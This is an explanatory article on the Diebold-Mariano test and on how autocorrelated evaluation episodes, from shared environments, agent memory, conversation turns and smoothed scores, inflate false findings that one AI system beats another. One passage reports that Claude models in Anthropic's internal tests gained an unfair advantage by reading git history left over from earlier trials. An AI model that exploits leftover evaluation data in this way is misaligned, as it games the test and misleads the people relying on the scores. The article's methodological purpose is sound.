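# The Diebold-Mariano test when AI systems are compared on serially dependent episodes

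## What the Diebold-Mariano test measures and assumes

The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test checks whether two forecasters have the same expected loss, where a loss is a number that grows with the severity of a mistake. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano devised it in the early 1990s for economic forecasts. It can be calculated from just two columns of losses on the same sequence of cases, so it can also be used to compare two language models or two trading agents. Such systems are often evaluated on episodes, which are successive attempts at a task, and the result of one episode may be correlated with earlier results. The DM test remains valid under some correlation of this kind, but not if there is too much.

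Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed the test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, a discussion paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, recalled that the journal *Econometrica* rejected the paper after a long delay, with a quarter-page report expressing bewilderment about why anyone would care about the subject. Another journal published it in 1995 as *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995). Its main contribution was its generality. The loss need not be the squared error, or even symmetric, and the forecast errors may be non-normal, have a nonzero mean, and be correlated both over time and between the two forecasters.

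### From losses to a test statistic

The analyst chooses a loss function before running the test. For an inflation forecast, the loss might be the squared error. For an agent that books travel, it might be 1 for a failed booking and 0 for a correct one, or the money lost to the mistake. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, stressed that the appropriate loss depends on the decision at hand, and that rankings may differ greatly between loss functions. A DM test compares two systems under one loss, so its result on the same episodes can change if the loss changes.

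Both systems then run on the same episodes, and the evaluator subtracts one loss from the other. The result for episode t is the loss differential:

d_t = (loss of system A on episode t) − (loss of system B on episode t)

A positive d_t favours B. Subtracting the two losses on the same episode removes much of the noise that comes from the episodes themselves, because an unusually hard episode raises both losses and may leave their difference almost unchanged. Diebold gave an extreme case in which each forecaster's loss is the sum of a common component, which drifts without settling around a fixed level, and a stable component of its own. Neither series of losses is stable, but the differential is, because the common component cancels in the subtraction. It cancels only if it affects both losses by the same amount. If a hard stretch of episodes raises A's loss twice as much as B's, part of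 the drift stays in d_t.

A difference between two sample averages settles little by itself. In Diebold's example, a survey of professional forecasters predicts inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, and forecasts extracted from bond prices have one of 1.92. The survey wins, but in any finite sample one of the two has to win, even if they are equally good in the long run. The DM test addresses the possibility of luck by taking as its null hypothesis

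E(d_t) = 0

where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that could have happened and not just over what did. The statistic, in the notation of Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, is

DM = √T × d̄ / σ̂

Here T is the number of episodes, d̄ is the sample mean of the loss differentials, and σ̂ is an estimate of their long-run standard deviation. Dividing σ̂ by √T gives the standard error of the mean, which is the typical distance between the sample mean and the true mean. DM is the number of standard errors by which the observed mean differs from zero. In large samples it follows a standard normal distribution when the null hypothesis is true, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Hansen and Timmermann, in their *Comment* on Diebold's retrospective, described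 the procedure as essentially a robust t-statistic. Any regression package can compute it by regressing d_t on a constant, using a standard error that allows for serial correlation.

The long-run standard deviation is the one unfamiliar ingredient. The autocovariance at lag k, γ(k), is the covariance between d_t and the value k episodes earlier. It is positive if episodes that favour B more than usual tend to precede, k episodes later, others that do the same. Dividing γ(k) by the ordinary variance γ(0) gives the autocorrelation, which runs from −1 to 1. The long-run variance adds all of these together:

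σ² = γ(0) + 2 × [γ(1) + γ(2) + γ(3) + …]

The formula includes the sum because the variance of an average contains a covariance for every pair of episodes, and each pair appears twice. If episodes are independent, every term in the brackets is zero, σ² is the ordinary variance, and DM reduces to the usual paired t-statistic. With positive autocorrelation, the average varies more than the ordinary variance implies. Diebold and Lopez warned that the correction can be substantial even if the differential is only weakly autocorrelated, because small autocovariances add up. An autocorrelation of 0.05 would be hard to notice on a graph, but if it persists over twenty lags, it triples the long-run variance, since 1 + 2 × 20 × 0.05 = 3.

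Diebold and Mariano's original test allows for serial correlation in its denominator, so it does not assume independent episodes. Users sometimes omit this allowance. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026), a study of the Australian electricity market, reports DM tests on daily differences in forecast error. Its main version of the test uses the ordinary sample standard deviation with no autocovariances, and it includes a version with seven lags as a sensitivity check. Two results reported as "Diebold-Mariano" can therefore use quite different standard errors.

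### What has to be true of the loss differential

Diebold presented the test as having a single assumption, that the differential d_t is covariance stationary. This means that its expected value is the same at every t, that the covariance between two of its values depends only on how far apart they are in time, and that its variance is positive and finite. The test assumes nothing about how the forecasters work. If the condition holds, Diebold wrote, the normal distribution follows and "there's nothing more to do".

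Covariance stationarity alone does not make the DM test valid. Suppose a coin toss before the first episode decides which of two systems gets the faster server for the entire run, and the faster server lowers a system's loss by 1. The differential d_t is then +1 plus independent noise on every episode, or −1 plus independent noise on every episode. Its expected value over both outcomes of the toss is zero, its variance is finite, and the covariance between any two episodes is the same, so the series is covariance stationary. But its sample mean settles near +1 or −1 however long the run continues, so a DM test will almost always reject the null hypothesis of equal expected loss, even though it is true.

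The coin-toss series is not weakly dependent. In a weakly dependent series, correlation fades quickly enough with distance in time for the sample mean to obey a central limit theorem, which makes the mean approximately normal. Diebold and Lopez require the series to be both covariance stationary and "short-memory". Coroneo and Iacone list weak dependence and the central limit theorem among the test's key assumptions. Serially dependent episodes cause problems mostly when they violate this condition, or when the dependence is weak but the sample is too short to estimate σ well.

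Economic forecasters have a good reason to expect weak dependence. If someone predicts inflation three months ahead, every month, two successive forecasts share two months of surprises that neither could have foreseen, so their errors are correlated. Forecasts made three or more months apart share no such surprises, and their errors are uncorrelated if the forecasts are optimal under squared error. In general, the errors of an optimal forecast q steps ahead are correlated over at most q − 1 lags. Coroneo and Iacone point out that Diebold and Mariano relied on this when they estimated σ² from only the first q − 1 autocovariances, and that Diebold and Mariano verified the pattern in the data from their own application. Real forecasts can be less than optimal, and an agent that carries notes or errors from one episode to the next need not follow this pattern at all.

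Diebold defended the assumption as often a useful approximation, without claiming that it is ever exactly true. He argued that forecasters have every incentive to remove predictable patterns from their errors, and that instabilities common to both forecasters may cancel. Above all, he thought the assumption should be checked. One can plot d_t against time, inspect its autocorrelations, and test for trends, sudden breaks and a unit root, which makes the effects of shocks permanent, as in a random walk. He added that an apparent break need not violate the assumption if the series switches between regimes in a stable, recurring way.

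These checks should be routine because different departures from the assumption can distort the test in opposite directions. Coroneo and Iacone found that very strong autocorrelation makes the test reject true null hypotheses. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that when the expected differential changes over time, the standard test almost never rejects a true null of equal average accuracy in large samples, because the changing mean inflates the estimated variance. An evaluator who sees only the final DM value cannot tell which of these has happened.

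### False alarms and missed differences

Autocorrelation can worsen both the size and the power of a test, the two rates that statisticians use to describe its reliability. Size is the rate at which the test rejects a true null hypothesis. A 5% test should have a size of 0.05, so it should declare a difference in about five of every hundred comparisons between equally good systems. Power is the rate at which the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how large the real difference is, how noisy the differentials are and how many episodes there are.

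When the DM test has low power, a failure to reject is easy to mistake for evidence of equal accuracy. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two groups of neural-network forecasts of the S&P 500 stock index with a naive rule that predicts tomorrow's value to be today's. Over 966 trading days, the networks had slightly larger errors on average, and the DM test did not reject equal accuracy for either group. The paper attributes this result to a test set without enough power to show a meaningful difference, and does not conclude that the networks match the naive rule. This is the more careful reading, although most people would consider nearly four years of daily data plenty.

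Rankings can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model can rank first on a task without beating a simple benchmark by more than chance would explain. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, compared large pretrained forecasting models with networks trained from scratch on ten tasks (five US stocks, with two ways of measuring returns). Pretrained models came first on eight, but a one-sided DM test against a forecast of zero return found a significant advantage only for Chronos on Amazon's stock and Moirai-2.0 on Google's.

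### Forecasts, models and methods

Even when every assumption holds, a rejection supports a conclusion only about the forecasts being compared. Diebold spent most of his retrospective complaining that economists had used the test to compare models, when he and Mariano had meant it for comparing forecasts. A forecast here is the recorded output, and the test treats it the same way whether it comes from a survey, a market price, an expert's judgement or a proprietary model whose workings the evaluator never sees. A model is a description of how the data arise, with parameters that someone must estimate. Diebold argued that to learn which of two models describes the data better, one should use all the data to fit and compare them. Holding some back to generate artificial forecasts wastes information and, in his view, protects less against overfitting than people suppose.

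Hansen and Timmermann disagreed about how well testing on fresh data protects against false wins. They simulated researchers who search through many regressions on pure noise for one that beats the correct model, which has no predictors. When the researchers judged fit on the data used for estimation, the chance of an apparently significant win rose from 5% to more than 70% once they could choose among 25 candidate predictors. On fresh data, the chance reached 5% only when they searched over 4,845 regressions with four predictors each.

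sound for anyone who tunes a system and then tests it on new cases. With a finished AI system the dispute matters less, because the evaluator usually wants to know how well its outputs perform and has no statistical model to fit. In the published version of his retrospective, Diebold (2015) also allowed that comparisons on held-out data remain useful for learning how forecasters performed in particular historical periods.

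In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) test forecasting methods, which lie between a fixed set of outputs and a model. A method includes the model, the procedure that estimates its parameters and the choice of estimation data (Giacomini and White, 2003, the working paper). A large, correct model with badly estimated parameters can forecast worse than a small, wrong one. To capture this, Giacomini and White refit both models on a moving window of recent data before each forecast, so that estimation errors affect the losses.

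The same distinction applies to machine learning, where two training runs of one recipe can produce systems of different quality. The electricity study states that its tests concern the forecasts of the fitted models and omit the randomness of training. A rejection there is evidence only that one fitted model outperforms another. Evidence that its recipe would win again after retraining would have to come from more training runs rather than more test days.

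The DM null concerns the average loss differential, so a rejection supports the claim that one system will stay ahead only if the expected differential stays the same in future episodes. Giacomini and White test whether information available today can predict which method will do better next time. Their null hypothesis is that it cannot. They choose some of that information, such as which method has done better lately, and check whether it predicts the future loss differential. If it does, a regression of the differential on that information indicates which method to use next.

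Two systems can perform equally on average and still violate this stricter null. If A is better by 0.2 on easy episodes and B by 0.2 on equally many hard ones, the average differential is zero, but anyone who knows an episode's difficulty in advance can pick the better system. *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) reports a milder case, in which an intervention lowered an agent's prediction loss by 0.014 in calm markets and by 0.043 in volatile ones. A single pooled DM test would have hidden this threefold gap. McCracken (2020), in a paper also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, criticizes the stricter null and set out to clarify how unlikely it is ever to hold. If it is nearly always false, rejecting it adds little information, and the useful result is the estimate of when each system does better.

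### Two systems over 200 episodes

An invented comparison makes the arithmetic concrete. Systems A and B, both fixed, run on the same T = 200 consecutive episodes. The mean loss differential is 0.07, in favour of B, and the standard deviation of the differentials is 0.30. The differentials follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.6:

d_t − μ = 0.6 × (d_{t−1} − μ) + u_t

where μ is the expected differential and u_t is a fresh, independent shock. Each episode thus inherits, on average, 60% of the previous episode's deviation from μ. The autocorrelation is 0.6 at lag one, 0.36 at lag two and about 0.006 at lag ten. It fades fast enough to count as weak dependence, so the DM test is in principle applicable here.

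An evaluator who overlooks the autocorrelation would compute:

- standard error = 0.30 / √200 = 0.0212
- t = 0.07 / 0.0212 = 3.30
- two-sided p-value of about 0.001

The p-value of 0.001 is the probability of a mean at least this far from zero if A and B were equally good. Both the p-value and the 95% confidence interval, from about 0.028 to 0.112, overstate the evidence for B because they use a standard error of 0.0212, which assumes that the 200 episodes are independent. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, the mean varies considerably more than that.

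## Why consecutive AI evaluation episodes are dependent

The coefficient of 0.6 in the comparison of A and B was an assumption. Real evaluations can produce autocorrelation of that size in several ways. The cause determines whether subtracting one system's loss from the other's removes the autocorrelation, and how far apart two episodes must be before they are unrelated.

### Episodes that start from a clean state

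If an evaluator draws each task independently at random from a large pool and restores each system and its surroundings to the same starting state before every attempt, the loss differentials are independent. Their order then doesn't matter, and an ordinary paired t-test is enough. Many benchmarks made up of single questions nearly meet these conditions.

Agents need more care because they change files and databases as they work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting every trial from a clean environment. Leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude models gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a log of code changes) from earlier trials.

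Shuffling the results after a dependent run does not make the episodes independent. It leaves the mean and the mean's true variance unchanged, but it loses the original order, which the evaluator needs to estimate the autocovariances and, from them, that variance.

### A shared environment, and what pairing removes

Consecutive episodes can be dependent because some of the conditions they share cannot be reset. A trading agent faces much the same market today as yesterday, and a delivery planner may start an episode in traffic that was already heavy during the last one. Weather patterns last for days, which affects comparisons of AI weather models such as GraphCast. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates on coding tests fluctuate with the time of day, probably because traffic to the model slows its responses, but this observation is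 anecdotal and Anthropic has not measured the effect.

Subtraction removes such shared conditions only if they affect both losses equally, and a simple model gives the size of what is left otherwise. Let s_t be the difficulty of the surroundings in episode t, and write the loss of system i as

loss of i = a_i + b_i × s_t + e_{i,t}

where a_i is a baseline, b_i measures how strongly the loss rises with difficulty, and e_{i,t} is noise that is independent of the difficulty and from one episode to the next. Subtracting B's loss from A's gives

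d_t = (a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) × s_t + (e_{A,t} − e_{B,t})

When b_A and b_B differ, the autocovariance of d_t at any lag k ≥ 1 is (b_A − b_B)² times the autocovariance of s_t at the same lag. The difference is squared, so it doesn't matter which system is more sensitive.

Take b_A − b_B = 0.5, a difficulty with variance 1 and lag-one autocorrelation 0.9, and a noise difference with variance 0.25:

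- variance of d_t = 0.5² × 1 + 0.25 = 0.50
- lag-one autocovariance of d_t = 0.5² × 0.9 = 0.225
- lag-one autocorrelation of d_t = 0.225 / 0.50 = 0.45

Pairing still greatly reduces the variance of the difference between the losses. Suppose that b_A is 1.5, b_B is 1, and each system's noise has variance 0.125. The two losses then have lag-one autocorrelations of about 0.85 and 0.80. Their difference has a variance of 0.5, compared with 3.5 if the systems had run on separate, unrelated stretches of the same environment.

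An evaluator who looks only at the remaining lag-one autocorrelation of 0.45 can badly underestimate the dependence, because the noise lowers the autocorrelation at every lag by the same factor without making it fade any faster. If the difficulty follows a first-order autoregression, the autocorrelation of d_t at lag k is 0.5 × 0.9^k. It is still 0.17 at lag ten, and the long-run variance is ten times the ordinary variance. If d_t itself followed a first-order autoregression with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.45, the autocorrelation would fade almost completely within five or six episodes, and the long-run variance would be only 2.6 times the ordinary variance.

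Equal sensitivity is a strong assumption, especially when one system is better. If A fails twice as often as B in all conditions, then b_A is twice b_B, and every hard stretch widens the gap between them. Systems can also differ in their methods. On one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, Anthropic found that some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. With a tight memory limit, the installation crashes before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library, which needs far less memory. Across the benchmark, removing the resource limits raised one Claude model's success rate by 6 percentage points, and the effect varied among Anthropic's models. The experiment changed the limits deliberately and did not follow them over time, so it is evidence of unequal sensitivity but not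 of autocorrelation. On a shared cluster where the available memory rises and falls over hours, unequal sensitivity and autocorrelation would occur together.

Pairing also requires both systems to face the same s_t. If A runs a list of tasks in the morning and B runs the same list in the afternoon, matching results by task removes the effect of task difficulty but not the effect of server state. Running the two systems side by side, or alternating them, removes more of the server effect.

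### Overlapping forecast horizons

Overlapping forecasts, as in the earlier inflation example, have correlated errors even when they are optimal. To derive how far the correlation extends, Diebold and Lopez start from the standard representation of a stationary series as a weighted sum of uncorrelated shocks:

y_t = μ + ε_t + ψ₁ε_{t−1} + ψ₂ε_{t−2} + …

At time t, a forecaster who wants to predict y_{t+h} knows the shocks up to ε_t. The best linear forecast uses all of them, and its error consists of the shocks still to come:

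error = ε_{t+h} + ψ₁ε_{t+h−1} + … + ψ_{h−1}ε_{t+1}

The forecast made one period later has an error that runs from ε_{t+h+1} back to ε_{t+2}. The two errors share h − 1 shocks, those from ε_{t+2} to ε_{t+h}. Errors from forecasts made k periods apart share h − k shocks, and none once k reaches h, so the errors can be correlated only up to lag h − 1. For a random walk, where every shock keeps its full weight, the autocorrelation at lag k is 1 − k/h. The errors of five-day forecasts made every day therefore have autocorrelations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at lags one to four, and zero after that. The same overlap occurs when an evaluator scores a trading agent every evening on its return over the next five days, since four of those days also count towards the next evening's score.

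A DM test needs the autocorrelation of the loss differential, which may differ from that of the errors. Suppose that loss is squared error, that B's forecast is optimal with error e_t, and that A's forecast is always higher than B's by a constant c. Then

d_t = (e_t − c)² − e_t² = c² − 2c × e_t

and d_t has exactly the autocorrelation of e_t. If A's forecast instead differs from B's by fresh, independent noise n_t with mean zero, then d_t = n_t² − 2n_t × e_t, and all its autocovariances are zero, however long the horizon. Diebold and Lopez pointed out that correlation due to overlap may be absent from the differential even when it is present in both sets of errors, and that the data can settle which case applies.

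The limit of h − 1 lags holds only if the forecasts use all the available information. If a series follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and a forecaster always predicts its long-run mean, the error is the series' deviation from that mean, so its autocorrelation at lag k is 0.9^k. Even for one-step-ahead forecasts, where optimal errors would be uncorrelated, the autocorrelation at lag ten is 0.35. Coroneo and Iacone name naive benchmarks like this one as a common source of strongly autocorrelated loss differentials. They add that errors can be noticeably correlated when the evaluation sample is short or when the forecast is optimal for a different loss. For example, a forecaster who is hurt more by predicting too low than too high will add a safety margin, and if that margin grows in uncertain periods, the errors will tend to have the same sign for as long as the uncertainty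 lasts.

Optimal forecasts can also exceed the limit, because uncorrelated errors need not be independent. Diebold and Lopez give the example of errors whose variance depends on the recent past, as in financial markets, where large surprises tend to follow large surprises. The square of the next error is then predictable even though its sign is not. If the forecasts are compared on squared errors, s_t is the market's volatility, and d_t will be autocorrelated unless volatility raises both losses equally.

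The documentation for Aptech's statistical software describes a DM test that sets the bandwidth, and so the number of autocovariances in the standard error, to h − 1, where h is the forecast horizon. An evaluator comparing agents on consecutive episodes has no forecast horizon and would naturally enter h = 1. The standard error would then include no autocovariances, as in the main version of the test in the electricity study.

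### Memory carried from one episode to the next

An agent that keeps notes can make its own episodes dependent, even if the tasks arrive at random. Suppose agent A can save a wrong note about how a refund system works. If the note is present in one episode, it remains in the next with probability 0.7, and if it is absent, A writes it with probability 0.1. A fails whenever the note is present and succeeds otherwise. B has no memory and always succeeds. For a two-state process like this, the lag-one autocorrelation is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the autocorrelation at lag k is 0.6^k. This is the same pattern as in the 200-episode comparison, and pairing cannot remove it because B has no such note. If both agents had memories that went wrong independently, the autocovariance of d_t at each lag would be the sum of the autocovariances of their losses.

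In *PATH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that accumulate experience, Yang, Zhang and colleagues define an agent's expected performance on a task q as P_q(H), where H is the ordered list of tasks the agent has already processed. Performance is path-dependent if P_q(H) varies with the content and order of H. To measure this, they kept the underlying language model fixed and let eight agents store examples, memories or skills. They then repeated one probe task at intervals among 100 other tasks.

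In code-generation sequences where most of the other tasks were likely to interfere with the probe, the average change from the first probe score to the later ones ranged from a gain of 7.0 percentage points for the agent HippoRAG-v2 to a loss of 8.4 points for the agent AWM. These average changes cannot be used to calculate autocorrelation, but they show that experience can help one agent and harm another, and that it can alter later scores by more than the gaps between many competing systems.

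The tasks themselves can also form a chain. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, an agent makes six purchases in six sessions, and each new item must fit the earlier purchases, as a television stand must fit the television. A wrong choice in the first session can therefore spoil the later ones. The paper contrasts this with a benchmark that runs independent tasks one after another, where an earlier session can affect a later one only through what the agent has stored. Clearing the agent's memory would make the episodes in that benchmark independent. In the shopping tasks, an agent without its memory would have to guess for most of its purchases, and the natural unit for a significance test is the whole chain of six sessions.

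### Turns in a conversation

Conversations combine both kinds of link, because a language model's reply depends on everything said so far and the user's next message depends on that reply. Anthropic notes that mistakes can propagate and compound over an agent's many turns. Yet evaluators often score each turn separately and analyse thousands of turns as if they were independent.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured this dependence in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots. The conversations contained 11,639 pairs of turns, and Schessl calculated 66 metrics for each pair. The average lag-one autocorrelation for each type of metric ranged from 0.057 for the distance between the numerical representations of consecutive turns to 0.928 for running totals.

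Schessl then tested which metrics correlated with a language model's turn-level labels for manipulative behaviour. When he pooled all turns as if they were independent, 81 associations were significant after adjusting for multiple testing. Only 47 of these also passed two further tests, one with a reduced sample size and one that resampled whole conversations, so he dropped 42% of them.

He had set aside 50 conversations to see which findings would replicate. Of the associations that had passed the correction in the other 152 conversations, 57% (25 of 44) were significant again in the same direction, compared with 30% (9 of 30) of those that had passed only the pooled test. The correction seems to have removed mostly weak findings, but autocorrelation may not be what made them weak, because any stricter threshold selects larger effects, which replicate more often. Autocorrelation was also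 a poor guide to which findings would replicate. All three findings based on rolling windows did, although their autocorrelation averaged 0.91, while both findings based on text compression failed to, although theirs averaged only 0.11.

The study has a single author and only five users, and it tests correlations between a metric and a label, whereas a DM test concerns the mean of a loss differential. This distinction affects the correction itself. For the reduced sample size, Schessl used

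n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the lag-one autocorrelation of the metric. This is the effective sample size for the mean of a long first-order autoregression, that is, the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well. A correlation involves two series, and its precision depends on both. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the appropriate formula to the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1935. For two first-order autoregressions that are unrelated to each other, it is

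n × (1 − ρ_x ρ_y) / (1 + ρ_x ρ_y)

where ρ_x and ρ_y are the two autocorrelations. Schessl took his version from oceanography, but climate researchers also use the two-series formula, for example in *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences*.

The two formulas can lead to different conclusions. Schessl's worked example has 200 turns and a metric whose autocorrelation is 0.8 and whose correlation with the label is 0.15. The table shows the results of Bartlett's formula for this example at different autocorrelations of the label.

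| Autocorrelation of the label | Effective sample size | t | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 123 | 1.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 1 (limiting case) | 22 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Schessl's formula gives the last row whatever the label's autocorrelation. It is correct only in the limit where the label hardly ever changes. Otherwise, with positive autocorrelation, it is too strict. Manipulative turns probably come in runs, so some correction was necessary, but a few of the 34 rejected associations may have failed only because the formula is too strict. Labels assigned purely at random have zero autocorrelation, so the effective sample size is the full n and the pooled test's false-positive rate stays near 5%, even for the most autocorrelated metrics. Schessl wrongly puts the rate for those metrics at about 70%.

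The one-series formula suits a DM test because the test concerns the mean of a single series, d_t. But the formula is valid only if d_t is a first-order autoregression. In the earlier shared-environment example, the autocorrelation started at 0.45 and faded slowly. The formula would give a long-run variance of 2.6 times the ordinary variance, when the true factor was ten.

### Cumulative and smoothed scores

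Taking rolling averages of independent episodes can also create autocorrelation. Two neighbouring 20-episode rolling means share 19 episodes, so if the episodes are independent, the means have an autocorrelation of 19/20 = 0.95. Schessl found 0.91 for metrics with a window of this length. He also smoothed his strongest single metric exponentially, giving a weight of 0.3 to the newest value and 0.7 to the previous smoothed value. Its autocorrelation rose from 0.06 to 0.70, almost exactly what this smoothing would produce from independent values.

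Smoothing the loss differentials d_t barely changes their mean but makes them look much less variable. If the d_t are independent, a 20-episode rolling mean has a twentieth of their variance, so a standard error that ignores the overlap between windows is about 4.5 times too small and the t-statistic about 4.5 times too large. Running totals are worse, because the sum of independent differentials is a random walk, with a trend if one system is better. The DM test should therefore use the loss from each episode, not a leaderboard score or a moving average from an evaluation dashboard.

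Schessl advises analysts to prefer changes in a metric to its level. Doing so reduced the autocorrelation of his strongest cumulative metric from 0.93 to 0.12. This is good advice for a running total of loss differentials, since the change from one episode to the next is d_t. But taking changes in d_t would make the comparison uninformative, because the average change over a run is (d_T − d_1) / (T − 1), which depends only on the first and last episodes and has an expected value of zero however much better one system is.

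## How autocorrelation produces false findings of superiority

The correct standard error for systems A and B is twice the 0.0212 used so far, and with it B's advantage over A is no longer significant at the 5% level.

### The variance of a correlated average

The mean of T differentials is their sum divided by T, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by T². The variance of a sum contains one covariance for every ordered pair of terms. Laid out as a T × T grid, these covariances have T copies of γ(0) on the main diagonal. At distance k from it there are two shorter diagonals, one on each side, each with T − k copies of γ(k). Adding up the grid gives

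Var(d̄) = (1/T) × [γ(0) + 2 × Σ (1 − k/T) × γ(k)]

where the sum runs over lags k from 1 to T − 1. If the run is long compared with the reach of the dependence, 1 − k/T is close to 1 at every lag that matters, and the bracket becomes the long-run variance.

In a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ, γ(k) equals γ(0) × ρ^k. The powers of ρ add up to ρ/(1 − ρ), so correlation multiplies the variance of the mean by

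1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

For A and B, with ρ = 0.6, the factor is 1.6/0.4 = 4. (The exact value for 200 episodes, with the 1 − k/T terms left in, is 3.96.) The comparison becomes:

- effective sample size = 200 / 4 = 50
- standard error = 0.0212 × √4 = 0.0424
- t = 0.07 / 0.0424 = 1.65
- two-sided p-value of about 0.10

The 95% confidence interval now runs from about −0.013 to 0.153. B may well be better, but two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large in about one in ten such runs.

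### How often the uncorrected test is wrong

Suppose A and B really are equally good. The uncorrected test rejects the null whenever the mean differential is more than 1.96 × 0.0212 = 0.0416 from zero. That is only 0.98 of the true standard error, and a normal variable strays that far 33% of the time. For a variance factor F, the size of a nominal 5% test in large samples is

2 × [1 − Φ(1.96/√F)]

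where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Autocorrelation ρ | Variance factor F | Size of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.07% |
| −0.3 | 0.54 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 4.00 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 9.00 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19.00 | 65% |

T does not appear in the formula, so running more episodes doesn't help. The true and uncorrected standard errors shrink at the same rate. With ρ = 0.6, the uncorrected standard error is half the true one at both 200 and 20,000 episodes.

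Stricter thresholds reduce false findings, but not to the nominal rate. With a factor of 4, a nominal p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a true one of about 0.10, as happened with A and B. Corrections for multiple testing don't solve the problem either, because they are valid only if the individual p-values are correct. An evaluator who compares ten pairs of systems might apply the Bonferroni correction and require p < 0.005 for each. If the two systems in every pair are equally good and the differentials have ρ = 0.6, each test still has a 16% chance of rejecting, so the evaluator should expect 1.6 false findings instead of 0.05.

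Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect, making the uncorrected test reject too rarely. An agent that overreacts to each failure, and so tends to do well after a bad episode and badly after a good one, can produce differentials that alternate around their mean. High and low values then cancel, so the average is more precise than the ordinary formula implies. At ρ = −0.5, the uncorrected test rejects a true null less than once in a thousand runs, but it also misses real differences that a correct test would find.

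### The original correction and what h = 1 does to it

Diebold and Mariano's own standard error allows for autocorrelation up to lag h − 1, the limit for optimal forecasts h steps ahead. They estimated the long-run variance as

σ̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 × [γ̂(1) + … + γ̂(h − 1)]

where each γ̂(k) is a sample autocovariance, the sum of the products (d_t − d̄)(d_{t−k} − d̄) divided by T.

In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction for small samples, which many papers now apply by default. It multiplies the DM statistic by

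√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and compares the result with a Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has slightly wider critical values than the normal. The factor compensates for a bias in σ̂². Sample autocovariances measure deviations from the sample mean, which lies closer to the data than the true mean does, so they come out too small on average. If the differentials are independent, the expected value of σ̂² is exactly the true variance times the expression under the root. For 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, the factor is 0.66, a substantial reduction. For 200 episodes and h = 1 it is √(199/200) = 0.9975.

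With h = 1, which omits every autocovariance, the corrected statistic is algebraically identical to the ordinary paired t-statistic. For A and B, the correction lowers the statistic only from 3.30 to 3.29, and the false-positive rate stays at about 33%. The correction adjusts for error in estimating the included autocovariances, not for the omission of others. Researchers can therefore accurately report a Diebold-Mariano test with the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction without having accounted for serial correlation.

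One workaround is to enter an h larger than the forecast horizon, solely to include more lags. With h = 5, the true autocovariances of the example would give a variance factor of 1 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + 0.130) = 3.61, close to the correct 4. However, with a larger h, the variance estimate can be badly wrong in short samples.

### Negative variance estimates

The estimate of the long-run variance that stops at lag h − 1 can be negative, even though the true variance cannot. For example, if eight differentials alternate between +1 and −1, their mean is 0, γ̂(0) is 1 and γ̂(1) is −7/8. With h = 2, the estimate is 1 − 2 × 7/8 = −0.75. The test statistic requires the square root of this estimate, so it cannot be computed.

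The estimate of the long-run variance is often negative when the sample is small and the forecasts are made several steps ahead. Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates to be rare, and Clark (1999), in *Finite-sample properties of tests for equal forecast accuracy*, found them in fewer than 3% of simulated samples and dropped those samples. Both had looked only at forecasts one or two steps ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, extended the simulations to six steps, with 10,000 simulated samples for each setting. At six steps, about 20% of the estimates were negative with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with eight, but negative estimates were rare with 64. Negative estimates became somewhat less frequent as the serial correlation rose, and whether the two forecasts were equally accurate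 made little difference.

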